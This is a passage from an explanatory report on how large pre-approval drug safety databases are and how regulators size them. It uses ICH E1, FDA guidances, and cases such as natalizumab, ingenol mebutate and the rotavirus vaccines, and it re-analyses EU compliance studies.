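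*Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, a set of recommendations for doctors in the Middle East and North Africa, reports that patients in the trials had received an average of about 18 monthly doses and that 1 in 1,000 had developed PML (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000). At that rate, a group of 100 patients followed for a year would have had about a 10% chance of including a case, and probably less, because the risk was still rising at the end of the year.

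The size of the increase in risk became clear only after thousands of people had taken natalizumab for several years. Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, estimated the risk by length of treatment, whether patients had antibodies to the JC virus, and whether they had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. Among patients who had the antibodies and had taken such drugs, there were about 11 cases per 1,000 between months 25 and 48 of treatment, compared with at most 0.09 per 1,000 among patients without the antibodies.

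Treating thousands of patients for a year would not have measured the risk in year three. A group of 100 patients with both risk factors, followed through months 25 to 48, would have had about a two in three chance of including a case, but nobody knew in 2004 which patients those were.

The average risk across all users also rose as people stayed on the drug. In the 2012 analysis it was 2.1 per 1,000, or 212 cases among 99,571 patients, according to MDedge, a medical news service. By mid-2015 it was almost 4 per 1,000. These averages include everyone who had received even one dose, so they understate the risk to long-term users.

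Natalizumab is still in use because it prevents relapses well and doctors can now estimate a patient's risk. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) reports a risk of 1 in 855 for patients with high antibody levels, rising to 1 in 113 after two to four years of treatment. It also describes recommendations to test antibodies about every six months and to stop the drug if the level becomes high. The overall rate was 3.43 per 1,000 in February 2024, somewhat lower than in 2015, possibly in part because of this screening.

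### Ingenol mebutate: three days of treatment and three years of follow-up

Ingenol mebutate, sold as Picato, was a gel for actinic keratosis, rough patches of skin caused by years of sun exposure. Doctors treat the patches partly because some turn into squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Patients used the gel once a day for two or three days, which is far too short a course for E1 to cover.

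The European Union authorised the gel in November 2012. In its assessment, EMA counted 1,165 patients who had used it in 13 studies and 632 who had used the same gel without the active ingredient. For the two main trials on the face and scalp, 25 patients per group would have been enough to show that the gel worked. The company enrolled about 125 per group to estimate how often the common side effects occurred.

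Those side effects were mostly redness, flaking and crusting, which appeared within a day or so and healed within two to four weeks. The main trials ended on day 57. By then 0.3% of patients in both the gel and vehicle groups had developed squamous cell carcinoma in the treated area.

Investigators followed 198 patients, 184 of whom had used the active gel, for a further 12 months. None of the 184 developed this cancer in the treated area, but by the rule of three the risk could still have been as high as 1.6%. The follow-up had also accepted only patients whose patches had cleared completely. EMA recognised that the others might be at greater risk and that it could not draw a conclusion about long-term safety. It still judged the overall exposure adequate, approved the gel, and had the company commit to a three-year trial comparing it with imiquimod, an established cream for the same condition.

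EMA's *Assessment report* (2020) brought together the results of that trial and many others, including trials of ingenol disoxate, a closely related compound. The table shows the share of patients who developed skin tumours in the treated area.

| Compound and trials | Follow-up | Ingenol group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mebutate, nine trials on small areas | 8 weeks | 0.1% | 0.5% (vehicle) |
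| Disoxate, seven trials | 8 weeks | 0.7% | 0.6% (vehicle) |
| Mebutate after freezing the patches, one trial | 12 months | 0.6% | 2.5% (vehicle) |
| Mebutate as a second course, one trial | 12 months | 0.7% | 5.8% (vehicle) |
| Mebutate on larger areas, one trial | 14 months | 7.3% | 5.1% (vehicle) |
| Disoxate, four trials | 14 months | 7.7% | 2.9% (vehicle) |
| Mebutate on small areas, one trial | 3 years | 6.3% | 2.0% (imiquimod) |

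Chance could easily explain the differences in the first five rows but is a poor explanation for those in the last two. In the three-year trial, 15 of 240 patients on ingenol mebutate developed tumours, compared with 5 of 244 on imiquimod. The gap opened between about 3 and 18 months after treatment. In the disoxate trials, the groups began to diverge at around month five. An eight-week trial could not have found either difference, however many patients it had enrolled.

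Some of the warning signs came early. In one trial of ingenol mebutate on areas larger than the approved 25 square centimetres, 12 patients developed tumours in the treated skin, typically about a month after treatment. Nearly all of these patients were in Australia and had badly sun-damaged skin. A specialist review reclassified most of the tumours as keratoacanthomas, which grow quickly and then usually shrink. European regulators added this finding to the product information in 2017.

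To explain the later cancers, the company suggested that imiquimod might prevent cancer, which would make any other treatment look worse by comparison. A separate trial had found a similar gap between imiquimod and diclofenac, another treatment for the patches. The company also suggested that ingenol cleared the patches and so exposed cancers that were already there. EMA found this explanation insufficient because hidden cancers should have been found soon after treatment, and the excess appeared late. EMA could not rule out a third explanation, that doctors took more biopsies from ingenol patients because the drug's visible skin reactions revealed who had received it.

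The evidence that ingenol causes cancer is worrying but falls short of proof, particularly because the longer trials comparing ingenol mebutate with vehicle did not find a clear increase. EMA had to weigh this risk against a modest benefit. In a separate trial of four treatments, treatment was still successful after 12 months in 43% of patients given ingenol mebutate, compared with 82% of those given fluorouracil cream. In January 2020, the agency's safety committee recommended suspending the gel. The company gave up its authorisation on 11 February, and in April the committee concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits.

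Reports from doctors and patients after the launch had misleadingly suggested that most of the skin tumours appeared early. Of the 91 tumours reported, 67% had appeared within four months of treatment. In the long-term trials of the two ingenol compounds, however, 1.3% of patients had a skin cancer in the treated area before four months and 5.0% after. The difference did not surprise EMA, because people are less likely to connect a cancer with a gel they used for three days many months earlier. The same bias could affect E1's statement about early onset, if the "available information" behind it included such reports.

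Ingenol also shows a limitation of E1, which defines its six-month and one-year groups by how long people take a drug. For a three-day treatment, the important period is how long investigators keep checking people after they stop. Follow-up after treatment also matters for some long-term drugs. FDA's 2005 advice recommends following patients beyond the end of a study, including those who left early, if the drug stays in the body for a long time, settles in bone or brain, or could cause irreversible harm such as cancer. E1 has no such provision, which CIOMS counts among the guideline's main weaknesses.

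### Long-term data without a control group

Comparison groups made it possible to interpret the ingenol results, though only partly. But FDA observed in 2005 that long-term exposure data commonly came almost entirely from uncontrolled studies. A typical example is the extension study, in which patients complete a trial of perhaps 12 weeks, half on the drug and half on a placebo, and the company then offers everyone the drug for another nine months or more. This is a practical way to reach 100 patients at one year, since few people with a painful or progressive disease would accept a placebo for that long.

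An extension study can still reveal a harm that rarely occurs in people not taking the drug. FDA gives severe liver injury and aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, as examples. PML was another, and three cases were enough to halt the use of natalizumab.

It is much harder to tell whether a drug has caused a common disease. Suppose 2% of people like those in an extension study have a heart attack each year. Among 100 patients, there would be an average of two heart attacks in a year if the drug were harmless, and four if it doubled the risk. But even with a harmless drug, there would be four or more about 14% of the time. Harm is even harder to recognise when it resembles the disease being treated. If people with asthma have more attacks while using a new inhaler, the inhaler may be causing them, or the asthma may be getting worse.

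Comparing an extension study with published background rates only partly solves this problem. Patients who enter the extension have already tolerated the drug for 12 weeks, and those who felt worst have often left. The remaining patients may be healthier than the people the published rates are based on, which would make a harmful drug look safe.

FDA accepted that long-term controlled studies would remain unusual, and considered them most useful when earlier trials had raised a specific concern. Even then, they may be impractical. In 2019, EMA's scientific advisers reviewed the company's plan for a placebo-controlled trial of ingenol mebutate with at least 18 months of follow-up. They concluded that it would need far more patients than the company had proposed, and EMA's safety committee later questioned whether the trial was feasible.

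## When regulators ask for more patients or accept fewer

The seventh point of E1, published by FDA as *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), lists five kinds of exception to the guideline's figure of 1,500 patients for long-term drugs. Four call for more patients or longer treatment, and one allows fewer patients. E1 gives no numbers for these exceptions, so each company has to work out with its regulator what its drug needs. FDA has since published figures for a few diseases, some many times larger than E1's.

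### E1's five exceptions

A drug must be tested in more patients, for longer, or both if there is concern that its harms will appear late or worsen over time. That concern may come from animal studies, experience with related drugs, or how the drug behaves in the body, for instance if it builds up in tissue as amiodarone does. Testing more patients helps detect a suspected harm that is rare, and treating them for longer helps detect one that begins late.

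E1 also calls for more long-term data when a company needs to know how often a particular rare harm occurs. The company may suspect the harm because similar drugs have caused it, or because an early trial produced a warning sign, such as blood test results that predict severe liver injury. Even data from 10,000 patients would give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the harm affects 1 patient in 1,000, there would be ten cases on average, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

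A small benefit is another reason to test a drug in more patients, because even an uncommon harm could outweigh it. Suppose that a daily pill prevents a heart attack in 1 of every 200 healthy people who take it for a year. If none of the 100 patients in E1's one-year group suffers a certain serious harm, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 6 in 200. The pill might then injure six people for each one it helps. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 200, the same as the benefit, 600 patients would have to take the pill for a year without a case. E1 applies the same reasoning when the benefit is uncertain because the trials measured a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory result, in place of the outcome that matters to patients. For example, trials may show that a drug lowers blood sugar but not how many cases of kidney failure it will prevent.

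If patients already fall ill or die at a high rate, the trials may need enough patients to detect an increase in that rate of a size the company has specified in advance. Such a trial can need tens of thousands of people, as the rosiglitazone example showed.

The only reason E1 gives for accepting fewer patients is that few people have the condition. A company can't enrol 1,500 patients with a disease that affects 1,000. A missed harm would also injure fewer people in total. A drug that kills 1 user in 1,000 will kill five people if 5,000 take it and 1,000 if a million do. But each patient runs the same risk however many people take the drug. The argument for accepting fewer patients is stronger if the disease is also severe and has no other treatment.

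### FDA's 2005 guidance

In its March 2005 guidance on assessing risk before approval, FDA wrote that it was impossible to describe in detail an adequate safety database for every product. The agency kept E1's numbers for drugs for long-term use but changed which patients count towards them.

FDA left people who took only a single dose out of the 1,500. It also recommended that patients in the six-month and one-year groups receive doses generally in the therapeutic range, meaning doses suitable for treating the disease. This added little to E1, which already specified the dose intended for clinical use. FDA was more lenient in one respect, because it counted patients who had taken more than the dose the company finally proposed. Their data are especially informative about safety, whereas patients on a dose too weak to work might show few side effects even if the drug was dangerous.

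FDA added two reasons for a larger database. The first is that the recipients are healthy, as with a vaccine or a drug to prevent cancer. E1 had mentioned healthy people only as an example of a group in which few benefit. The second is that an effective alternative already on sale has proved safe. Patients who could take the older drug may gain little from the new one, and they would trade a known risk for an unknown one. Both reasons apply the same guidance's general rule that less uncertainty about a product's risks is acceptable when its benefits are smaller.

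The agency said it was not requiring databases larger than E1 recommends or suggesting that they should be the norm. It advised companies to discuss the size with its reviewers before the first human trials and again at later stages, which lets reviewers take account of what each trial finds. As a result, someone who reads only E1 cannot tell how many patients FDA wanted for a given drug.

For drugs that people take for less than six months in total, FDA gave no number. These drugs treat conditions ranging from acute stroke to mild headache, and the agency thought it difficult to offer one target for all. A patient with a mild headache has little to gain from a new drug and can usually take an old one, while a patient having a stroke may have much to gain and few alternatives.

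FDA accepts more uncertainty about treatments for life-threatening disease, especially where no satisfactory treatment exists. Suppose 300 patients have taken a new cancer drug that raises one-year survival from 50% to 70%. By the rule of three, a fatal side effect that none of them had could still kill up to 1% of future patients. That harm would be serious, but much smaller than the benefit of 20 extra survivors per 100 patients. US regulations allow a company developing a drug for a life-threatening disease to meet FDA as early as the end of phase 1 and agree on phase 2 trials that could support approval.

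FDA described the large simple safety study, usually a randomised trial that records only a few outcomes in a great many patients. Companies mostly run these studies after approval. FDA would consider asking for one before approval if earlier trials had shown a sign of possible harm, such as liver or muscle damage, that could affect its decision and that the remaining studies were unlikely to resolve.

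### Numbers for particular products

FDA has published separate patient numbers for diabetes drugs (*Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, 2020) and weight-loss drugs (*Obesity and Overweight*, 2025). FDA's *Migraine* (2018) applies E1 to drugs that stop a migraine attack, with an extra condition. The table compares all three with the agency's general advice on vaccines.

| Product | Status of the guidance | Exposure before approval | Main reason |
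|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes drugs | Draft, March 2020 | 4,000 patient-years in phase 3; 1,500 patients for one year; 500 for two years | Very many people will take the drug, generally for many years |
| Weight-reduction drugs | Draft, January 2025 | 3,000 patients on the drug and 1,500 on placebo, for one year | Patients already have high rates of illness and death |
| Acute migraine drugs | Final, February 2018 | E1's numbers; long-term patients must treat at least two attacks a month on average | Patients use the drug on and off for years |
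| Preventive vaccines | Final, March 2005 (general guidance) | No number, but a database larger than E1's may be appropriate | Recipients are healthy |

The largest numbers are in FDA's draft guidances on diabetes and weight reduction, neither of which is final. FDA's web pages still mark both as "not for implementation", and neither appears as final in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list running from 12 January to 20 October 2026. Even a final guidance, such as FDA's on migraine, is only a recommendation.

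The diabetes numbers replaced an approach from December 2008, the year after the pooled analysis of rosiglitazone appeared. FDA had advised companies to show that new diabetes drugs did not unacceptably raise the risk of heart disease, and many ran large trials to test for this. None of the trials found an increase in heart attacks or other events caused by poor blood supply, and some found a reduction. FDA's advisers reviewed the results in October 2018. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs* reports that members thought longer trials in more varied patients could replace the separate heart studies. Turner (2020), in *FDA’s New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*, records that FDA issued the new draft on 9 March 2020 and withdrew both the December 2008 guidance and an earlier 2008 draft on developing diabetes drugs.

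FDA did not explain how it chose 4,000 patient-years, but the draft asks for far more evidence than E1 does. If 1,500 patients take a drug for a year without a particular harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on that harm's rate at 0.2%, compared with 3% for E1's 100 patients. The one-year and two-year groups can overlap. If they do, they supply only 2,000 patient-years, and the company must get the other 2,000 from elsewhere in its phase 3 trials. The data must also come from controlled trials and controlled extensions, which makes late events much easier to interpret.

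The draft also asks for at least 500 patients with moderate to severe kidney disease, 600 with established heart or blood vessel disease, and 600 over 65. One patient can belong to several of these groups, but at least 1,200 patients in total should belong to one or more. FDA had learned from the heart trials that companies could enrol many such patients and that data from them were useful. According to Pink Sheet, industry objected that the recommendations were too rigid and the database unnecessarily large.

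FDA applies one of E1's exceptions to weight-reduction drugs, instead of the general standard, because people with obesity have a high background rate of illness and death. It chose 3,000 patients on the drug and 1,500 on placebo to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of an adverse event from 3% to 4.5%. The 80% is correct for a statistical test that looks only for an increase. The more usual test, which looks for a difference in either direction, has about a 70% chance of detecting that rise.

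Safety concerns about earlier weight-loss drugs also help explain the caution. The draft cites research on heart valve damage in people taking fenfluramine with phentermine, heart attacks and strokes in people taking sibutramine, and cancer in people taking lorcaserin. Detecting some of these harms requires a particular test as well as more patients. If a new drug acts on the family of serotonin receptors that doctors associate with valve damage, FDA wants patients to have repeated ultrasound scans of the heart. Without the scans, a trial of 3,000 patients could miss valve damage that had not yet caused symptoms.

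Companies want fewer patients and more flexibility. *Industry supports FDA’s draft guidance on weight management drugs, suggests some refinements* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that Eli Lilly called the 1,500 patients on placebo increasingly impractical, because the new drugs work so well that people are reluctant to join or stay in a placebo group. The US industry association, PhRMA, added that giving so many patients a placebo becomes harder to justify as better treatments appear. These objections are reasonable, but with 500 patients on placebo instead of 1,500, the chance of detecting the increase that FDA specified would fall from 80% to about 50%, even with 3,000 people still on the drug. Novo Nordisk and PhRMA also wanted flexibility over the 3,000 patients on the drug, so that companies could use data they already had.

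Even these larger databases would often miss a rare harm. *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s* (Coffey, 2026) reported in November 2026 that FDA was requiring a new warning on 12 drugs in the class that includes Ozempic and Zepbound. The agency's investigation suggested that the drugs may increase the risk of NAION, a rare condition in which the optic nerve loses its blood supply.

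FDA treats acute migraine drugs as long-term treatments because attacks recur for years, even though a patient may take a tablet only when one occurs. Slides from NIH (2020), the US government's medical research agency, list the requirement as 300 patients for six months and 100 for a year. A patient who treats two attacks a month with one dose each takes 24 doses a year. At that rate, it would take about seven and a half years to reach the equivalent of six months of daily treatment, the threshold for long-term use of intermittent drugs in FDA's 2005 guidance. The migraine guidance therefore applies E1 more broadly than the 2005 guidance did, though a patient takes much less of the drug in a year-long migraine trial than in a year of daily tablets. FDA also wants substantial experience at the highest dose and frequency the company proposes to sell. If the drug might narrow blood vessels,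 FDA may ask for studies in people with heart disease.

### The rotavirus trials

A vaccine given two or three times falls outside E1. Manufacturers usually test a new vaccine in about 5,000 to 10,000 people before it is licensed, according to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), by researchers from the vaccine companies Merck and Novavax. Merck's rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, needed about 70,000 infants because of problems with an earlier rotavirus vaccine.

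Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The first vaccine against it, RotaShield, received its US licence in 1998. Monitoring then linked it to intussusception, in which one section of bowel slides into the next like a folding telescope and can block it. There was about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. RotaTeq was in phase 2 at the time. Merck had to show that it did not carry a similar risk, and worked out the size of the trial as follows:

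- At the age of vaccination, there were about 50 cases per 100,000 infant-years without any vaccine.
- The company planned to count cases for 30 days after each of the first two doses and 42 days after the third, or 102 days per infant.
- Following 60,000 infants for 102 days gives about 16,800 infant-years, so a harmless vaccine would leave about eight cases, divided between the vaccine and placebo groups.

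To succeed, the trial had to show with 95% confidence that the vaccine multiplied the risk by no more than ten. Eight cases split evenly between the groups would meet that standard, but five on the vaccine and three on placebo would not, because the upper confidence limit would be about 10.7.

The upper limit could be as low as a tenfold increase only if the cases divided almost evenly between the two groups. This made the test much stricter than allowing an actual tenfold increase. The background rate is about 14 cases per 100,000 infants over 102 days, so ten times that would mean about 126 extra cases, compared with RotaShield's ten. As a second safeguard, Merck had an independent board that learned, after each confirmed case, whether the infant had received the vaccine. The board could recommend stopping the trial as soon as the vaccine group had significantly more cases, either over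 the full 42 days after a dose or in the first seven, when RotaShield's risk had been highest. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% to 91% chance of triggering this rule, and a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance.

Merck planned to enrol 60,000 infants and then add groups of 10,000, up to 100,000, until the result met the limit. It needed one extra group. Heyse and colleagues estimate that a trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000 infants. With so few cases expected, losing track of even two or three sick infants could have changed the result, so staff contacted each family on days 7, 14 and 42 after every dose. They completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants.

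The trial found a similar risk in both groups. A trial of a competing vaccine, Rotarix, also enrolled more than 60,000 infants and found no significant increase. Yet both vaccines probably do cause intussusception. *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a 2014 editorial by Glass and Parashar, puts the risk at about 1 to 5 cases per 100,000 infants, which took more than seven years of monitoring to establish in the United States. Among the 35,000 or so infants who received RotaTeq in the trial, that would be fewer than two extra cases. *Risk of Intussusception After Rotavirus Vaccination* (2017) says that the trials were not designed to find events rarer than 1 in 50,000, and even at that rate a group of 35,000 would average less than one case. The trials therefore gave good evidence against a risk as large as RotaShield's, but could not rule out a smaller one.

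Health authorities kept recommending the vaccines because the benefit was much larger than the risk. Glass and Parashar report that among the about 4.5 million babies born in the United States in a year, vaccination prevents an estimated 53,000 hospital admissions and causes 45 to 213 cases of intussusception.

Developers of newer rotavirus vaccines have used much smaller trials. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* gives their typical size as about 7,000 infants, so any risk as low as that of RotaTeq or Rotarix would have to be found by monitoring after launch. India licensed one of these vaccines, ROTAVAC, in 2014. About 4,700 infants in its trial received the vaccine, twice as many as received placebo. Six vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with two on placebo, which is close to what chance would produce, and all six cases began at least 112 days after a dose.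 But a vaccine as risky as RotaShield would have caused only about half an extra case, on average, among that many infants.

The same complication, intussusception, therefore led to a trial of 70,000 infants for one vaccine and 7,000 for another, ROTAVAC. By the time of the smaller trial, doctors had vaccinated millions of children with RotaTeq and Rotarix, and intussusception had proved rare. Most rotavirus deaths occur in poorer countries, where delaying a vaccine leads to more deaths. Regulators probably accepted fewer infants for these reasons, although ROTAVAC was a different vaccine and its risk was still uncertain. The number of people a product must be tested in depends on which harm the regulator fears, how much the product helps and who will receive it, and each can change as evidence accumulates.

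## How many patients new medicines are actually tested in

Few medicines are tested in anywhere near as many people as the 70,000 infants in RotaTeq's trial. Half of the new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023 each reached the market after fewer than 1,000 people had taken it. Most of these 250 medicines were for rare diseases or cancer. Only 25 were medicines for long-term use without an orphan designation, the kind E1 mainly concerns.

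### Counts from Britain, the EU and the United States

The oldest count is the Rawlins and Jefferys survey of British licence applications from 1987 to 1989, before ICH existed. Successful applications had a median of 1,480 people and a range of 129 to 9,400, as Duijnhoven and colleagues report. Unsuccessful ones had a median of 1,052 and a range of 43 to 15,962, so testing a drug in many people did not guarantee a licence.

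For the EU, Duijnhoven and colleagues studied all 200 medicines with a new active substance approved from 2000 to 2010 through the centralised procedure, in which one application covers every member state. They counted the people who had received at least one dose of each medicine, using the assessment reports that EMA publishes. Bouwman and colleagues did the same for the 498 medicines approved from 2011 to 2023. Both teams included healthy volunteers and people who took a single dose, who would not count towards the 1,500 under FDA's 2005 advice.

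The closest American equivalent is *The Impact of Variability in Patient Exposure During Premarket Clinical Development* (Cherkaoui, Pinnow and colleagues, 2021), which measured the safety databases of 339 drugs that the FDA approved between October 2002 and December 2014. The table gives the median number of people per medicine in each study.

| Type of medicine | EU, 2000–2010 | EU, 2011–2023 | US, 2002–2014 |
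|---|---|---|---|
| All non-orphan medicines | 1,708 | 1,787 | 1,606 |
| Non-orphan, long-term use (such as asthma drugs) | 2,338 | 2,253 | Not reported |
| Non-orphan, intermediate use (mostly cancer drugs) | 878 | 798 | Not reported |
| Non-orphan, short-term use (such as antibiotics) | 1,315 | 2,038 | Not reported |
| Orphan medicines | 438 | 333 | 393 |

The typical number of patients in whom a non-orphan medicine is tested has changed little since the late 1980s. E1 came into force during that time, so it does not seem to have made development programmes much larger overall. This fits the suggestion that its figure of 1,500 described what companies were already doing. But the British median covers all kinds of drug and does not measure how long patients were treated, so E1 could still have increased the number treated for six months or a year.

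The median stayed steady, but the spread grew. The middle half of non-orphan medicines were tested in 968 to 3,195 people in the earlier EU study and 781 to 3,351 in the later one. The median for short-term medicines rose by more than half, probably in part because of vaccines. Bouwman and colleagues counted 29 vaccines, with a median of 9,772 people, and the COVID-19 vaccines with conditional approval had a median of 18,904.

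Orphan medicines are tested in fewer patients than other medicines, so regulators are much less likely to see their rare harms before approval. If a harm affects 1 user in 1,000, there is an 83% chance of at least one case among 1,787 people, but only a 28% chance among 333.

Medicines that regulators approve through special routes also tend to be tested in few people. The EU can grant a conditional approval on incomplete data if the company agrees to supply the rest later, and the median for these medicines was 487 people. It can also approve a medicine under exceptional circumstances, when complete data may never be obtainable, and the median for those was 215. The median for standard approvals was 1,349. In the United States, Cherkaoui and colleagues found a median of 630 for drugs with priority review, which has a shorter deadline, and 1,735 for the rest. Many medicines approved through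 special routes are also orphan medicines or cancer drugs, so the route itself may not be why the numbers are small.

FDA reports that about 31,000 patients took part in the trials behind the 50 novel drugs it approved in 2024, an average of 620 per drug. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Agents in 2024* gives a mean of 569 participants and a median of 193, counting only the pivotal trials, which supply the main evidence that a drug works. These counts include patients on placebo and omit people who took the drug in earlier or supporting trials, so although they are much lower than the older figures, they do not show that American safety databases have shrunk since 2014.

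### Why the overall median fell

Bouwman and colleagues also plotted the yearly median for all medicines together. It was about 1,900 people in 2011 and generally below 900 from 2017. Yet the median for non-orphan medicines over the whole period was slightly higher than in the previous decade.

Much of the fall in the median comes from a change in the mix of medicines. Orphan medicines, which tend to be tested in fewer people, made up 20% of approvals in the earlier EU study and 35% in the later one. A larger share of small programmes lowers the median even if companies test every other medicine in as many people as before.

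The share of medicines tested in fewer than 1,000 people rose from 37% to 50% between the two studies. A rough estimate from the published counts is that growth in orphan medicines accounts for about 8 of those 13 percentage points. In the earlier study, 27% of non-orphan medicines and 79% of orphan medicines were tested in fewer than 1,000 people. If those two percentages had stayed the same while orphan medicines grew to 35% of approvals, the overall share would have risen to about 45%.

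The other 5 points come from changes within the two groups. The share tested in fewer than 1,000 patients rose to 32% among non-orphan medicines and 84% among orphan medicines. Part of this rise again reflects a change in the mix of medicines, because medicines for intermediate use, mostly cancer drugs, grew from 17% to 27% of the non-orphan group. The yearly medians cover all medicines, so they can't show whether companies also began to test ordinary long-term drugs in fewer patients after 2016.

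The two teams defined orphan medicines slightly differently. Bouwman and colleagues included any medicine that had orphan designation when EMA's committee gave its opinion, even if the company gave up the designation before approval. This may have added a little to the apparent growth, but orphan medicines also made up 185 of the 368 drugs that FDA approved from 2016 to 2023, according to *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration*.

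### How many long-term medicines meet E1

Bouwman and colleagues write that the share of medicines for long-term use tested in too few patients rose from 20% to 46%, and they cite this rise in calling for a revision of E1. The 46% is the 71 of 154 non-orphan medicines for long-term use that they counted as falling short of E1's six-month minimum of 300 patients. For 57 of those 71, however, the researchers could not find a usable six-month figure. A recount from the two papers suggests a much smaller change, and possibly none.

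| Non-orphan medicines for long-term use | 2000–2010 | 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 84 | 154 |
| Six months: at least 300 patients | 72 | 83 |
| Six months: fewer than 300 | 6 | 14 |
| Six months: no figure | 6 | 57 |
| One year: at least 100 patients | 70 | 126 |
| One year: fewer than 100 | 4 | 5 |
| One year: no figure | 10 | 23 |

Among the medicines with a six-month figure, 72 of 78 (92%) reached 300 patients in the earlier period and 83 of 97 (86%) in the later one. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six.

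The 46% is therefore the maximum for the later period, and is correct only if all 57 medicines without a figure were tested in fewer than 300 patients. If all 57 were tested in at least 300, the share below the threshold would be 9%. For the earlier period, the same two assumptions give 14% and 7%.

The 20% measures something slightly different. It appears to come from a remark by Duijnhoven and colleagues that about 80% of long-term medicines met the minimum requirements, a rounded figure for their six-month and one-year results. They counted 15 of 84 medicines, or 18%, as falling short at six months. Six of the 15 had fewer than 300 patients, six had no figure, and three had enough patients at six months but fewer than 1,000 in total.

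The teams also handled missing data differently. When an assessment report gave the number of patients treated for a year but not for six months, Duijnhoven and colleagues used the one-year number for both, since anyone treated for a year has also been treated for six months. Bouwman and colleagues do not appear to have done this. In their data, 57 medicines have no six-month figure but only 23 have no one-year figure, so they could have filled in at least 34 of the missing six-month figures.

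At least four of the medicines left blank must have met the six-month threshold. Of the 21 medicines that more than 5,000 people had taken, 17 had over 1,000 patients treated for a year. Those 17 must also have had over 1,000 patients treated for six months, but only 13 of the 21 are listed as such.

Filling gaps in this way can also undercount patients. If 250 patients took a drug for a year and 400 took it for six months, but the report gave only the one-year number, the earlier method would wrongly conclude that fewer than 300 took it for six months. Some of the six shortfalls in the 2000–2010 data may be errors of this kind.

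Bouwman and colleagues explain that some assessment reports gave exposure only in patient-years, which do not show how long each person took the drug. EMA may well have had the missing data when it approved these medicines, but outsiders often can't check from the public report whether a company met E1.

### A threshold that is not in E1

Both teams also checked whether medicines had been tested in at least 1,000 patients in total, a figure that E1 does not contain. Duijnhoven and colleagues describe the recommendation as 1,000 to 1,500 patients and use the lower end, and Bouwman and colleagues use the same cut-off.

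This extra test accounts for most of the decline in the one-year results. Bouwman and colleagues report that 113 of 154 medicines (73%) met the one-year criterion, compared with 67 of 84 (80%) in the earlier study. Medicines with at least 100 patients treated for a year but fewer than 1,000 in total are counted as not meeting it. Without the extra test, 126 of 154 (82%) met the criterion, compared with 70 of 84 (83%) in the earlier study. Among medicines with a one-year figure, the share with at least 100 patients treated for a year was 95% in the earlier period and 96% in the later one.

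Bouwman and colleagues say they required 1,000 patients in total for the six-month criterion, but their count of 83 medicines includes two with fewer. Excluding those two would only reduce the count to 81.

In both periods, about a quarter of long-term medicines were tested in fewer than the total of 1,500 patients given in E1. Three-quarters of medicines were tested in more than 1,462 patients in the earlier study and more than 1,523 in the later one. E1 only "anticipated" a total of 1,500, so a company that tested a medicine in 1,400 patients had not necessarily departed from the guideline.

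Orphan medicines are the least likely to meet the 1,000-patient rule. Bouwman and colleagues report that, of the 101 orphan medicines for long-term use in the later study, one met the six-month criterion and seven met the one-year criterion. Thirty-five had at least 100 patients treated for a year, but 28 of these missed the one-year criterion only because fewer than 1,000 people had taken them in total. E1 allows smaller numbers when few people have the disease, so a medicine that falls short may still be consistent with the guideline.

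Neither study covers exactly the same drugs as E1. Both count HIV medicines as long-term treatments, although E1 covers only drugs for conditions that are not life-threatening. Bouwman and colleagues define long-term use as more than a year, whereas E1 defines it as more than six months. The compliance rates are therefore approximate even where the data are complete.

### Did withdrawn medicines have smaller databases?

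In both European studies, the medicines that later left the market had typically been tested in more people before approval than the others, though chance could explain the difference. If testing more people prevents harm, the opposite might be expected. In the earlier study, the median was 2,161 people for the six medicines that had lost their authorisation, at least temporarily, and 1,694 for the rest. In the later one, it was 1,710 for 42 withdrawn medicines and 947 for those still on the market.

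These comparisons are weak evidence about safety. Six medicines are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. In the later study, the companies gave commercial reasons for withdrawing 41 of the 42 medicines, all except ingenol mebutate, the skin gel. Older medicines also had more time to be withdrawn. When the researchers checked in October 2025, a medicine approved in 2011 had been approved for about 14 years, and one approved in 2023 for about two. Because databases were larger in the earlier years, withdrawn medicines would tend to have larger databases even if size had no effect on withdrawal.

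Withdrawal is also a poor measure of harm. Hass, Lutter and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, point out that withdrawals are rare and may depend on more than a drug's safety. The physician Nicholas Downing and colleagues found 123 significant safety events after FDA approvals, only three of them withdrawals, according to RAPS's *Significant safety events found in a third of FDA*. Natalizumab is still in use even though it has caused fatal brain infections. Bouwman and colleagues found only one safety withdrawal in their data and conclude from this that companies' plans for managing risks after approval have been adequate. The low number doesn't establish that, because a medicine can injure many people and stay on sale.

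Studies with broader measures of harm have not found a clear benefit from larger databases either. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) followed 219 drugs that FDA had approved by the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. The number of people in the trials did not predict either outcome. Cherkaoui and colleagues found that non-orphan drugs with larger databases later had more safety issues added to their labels, and that those with smaller databases took longer to have their first safety problem identified.

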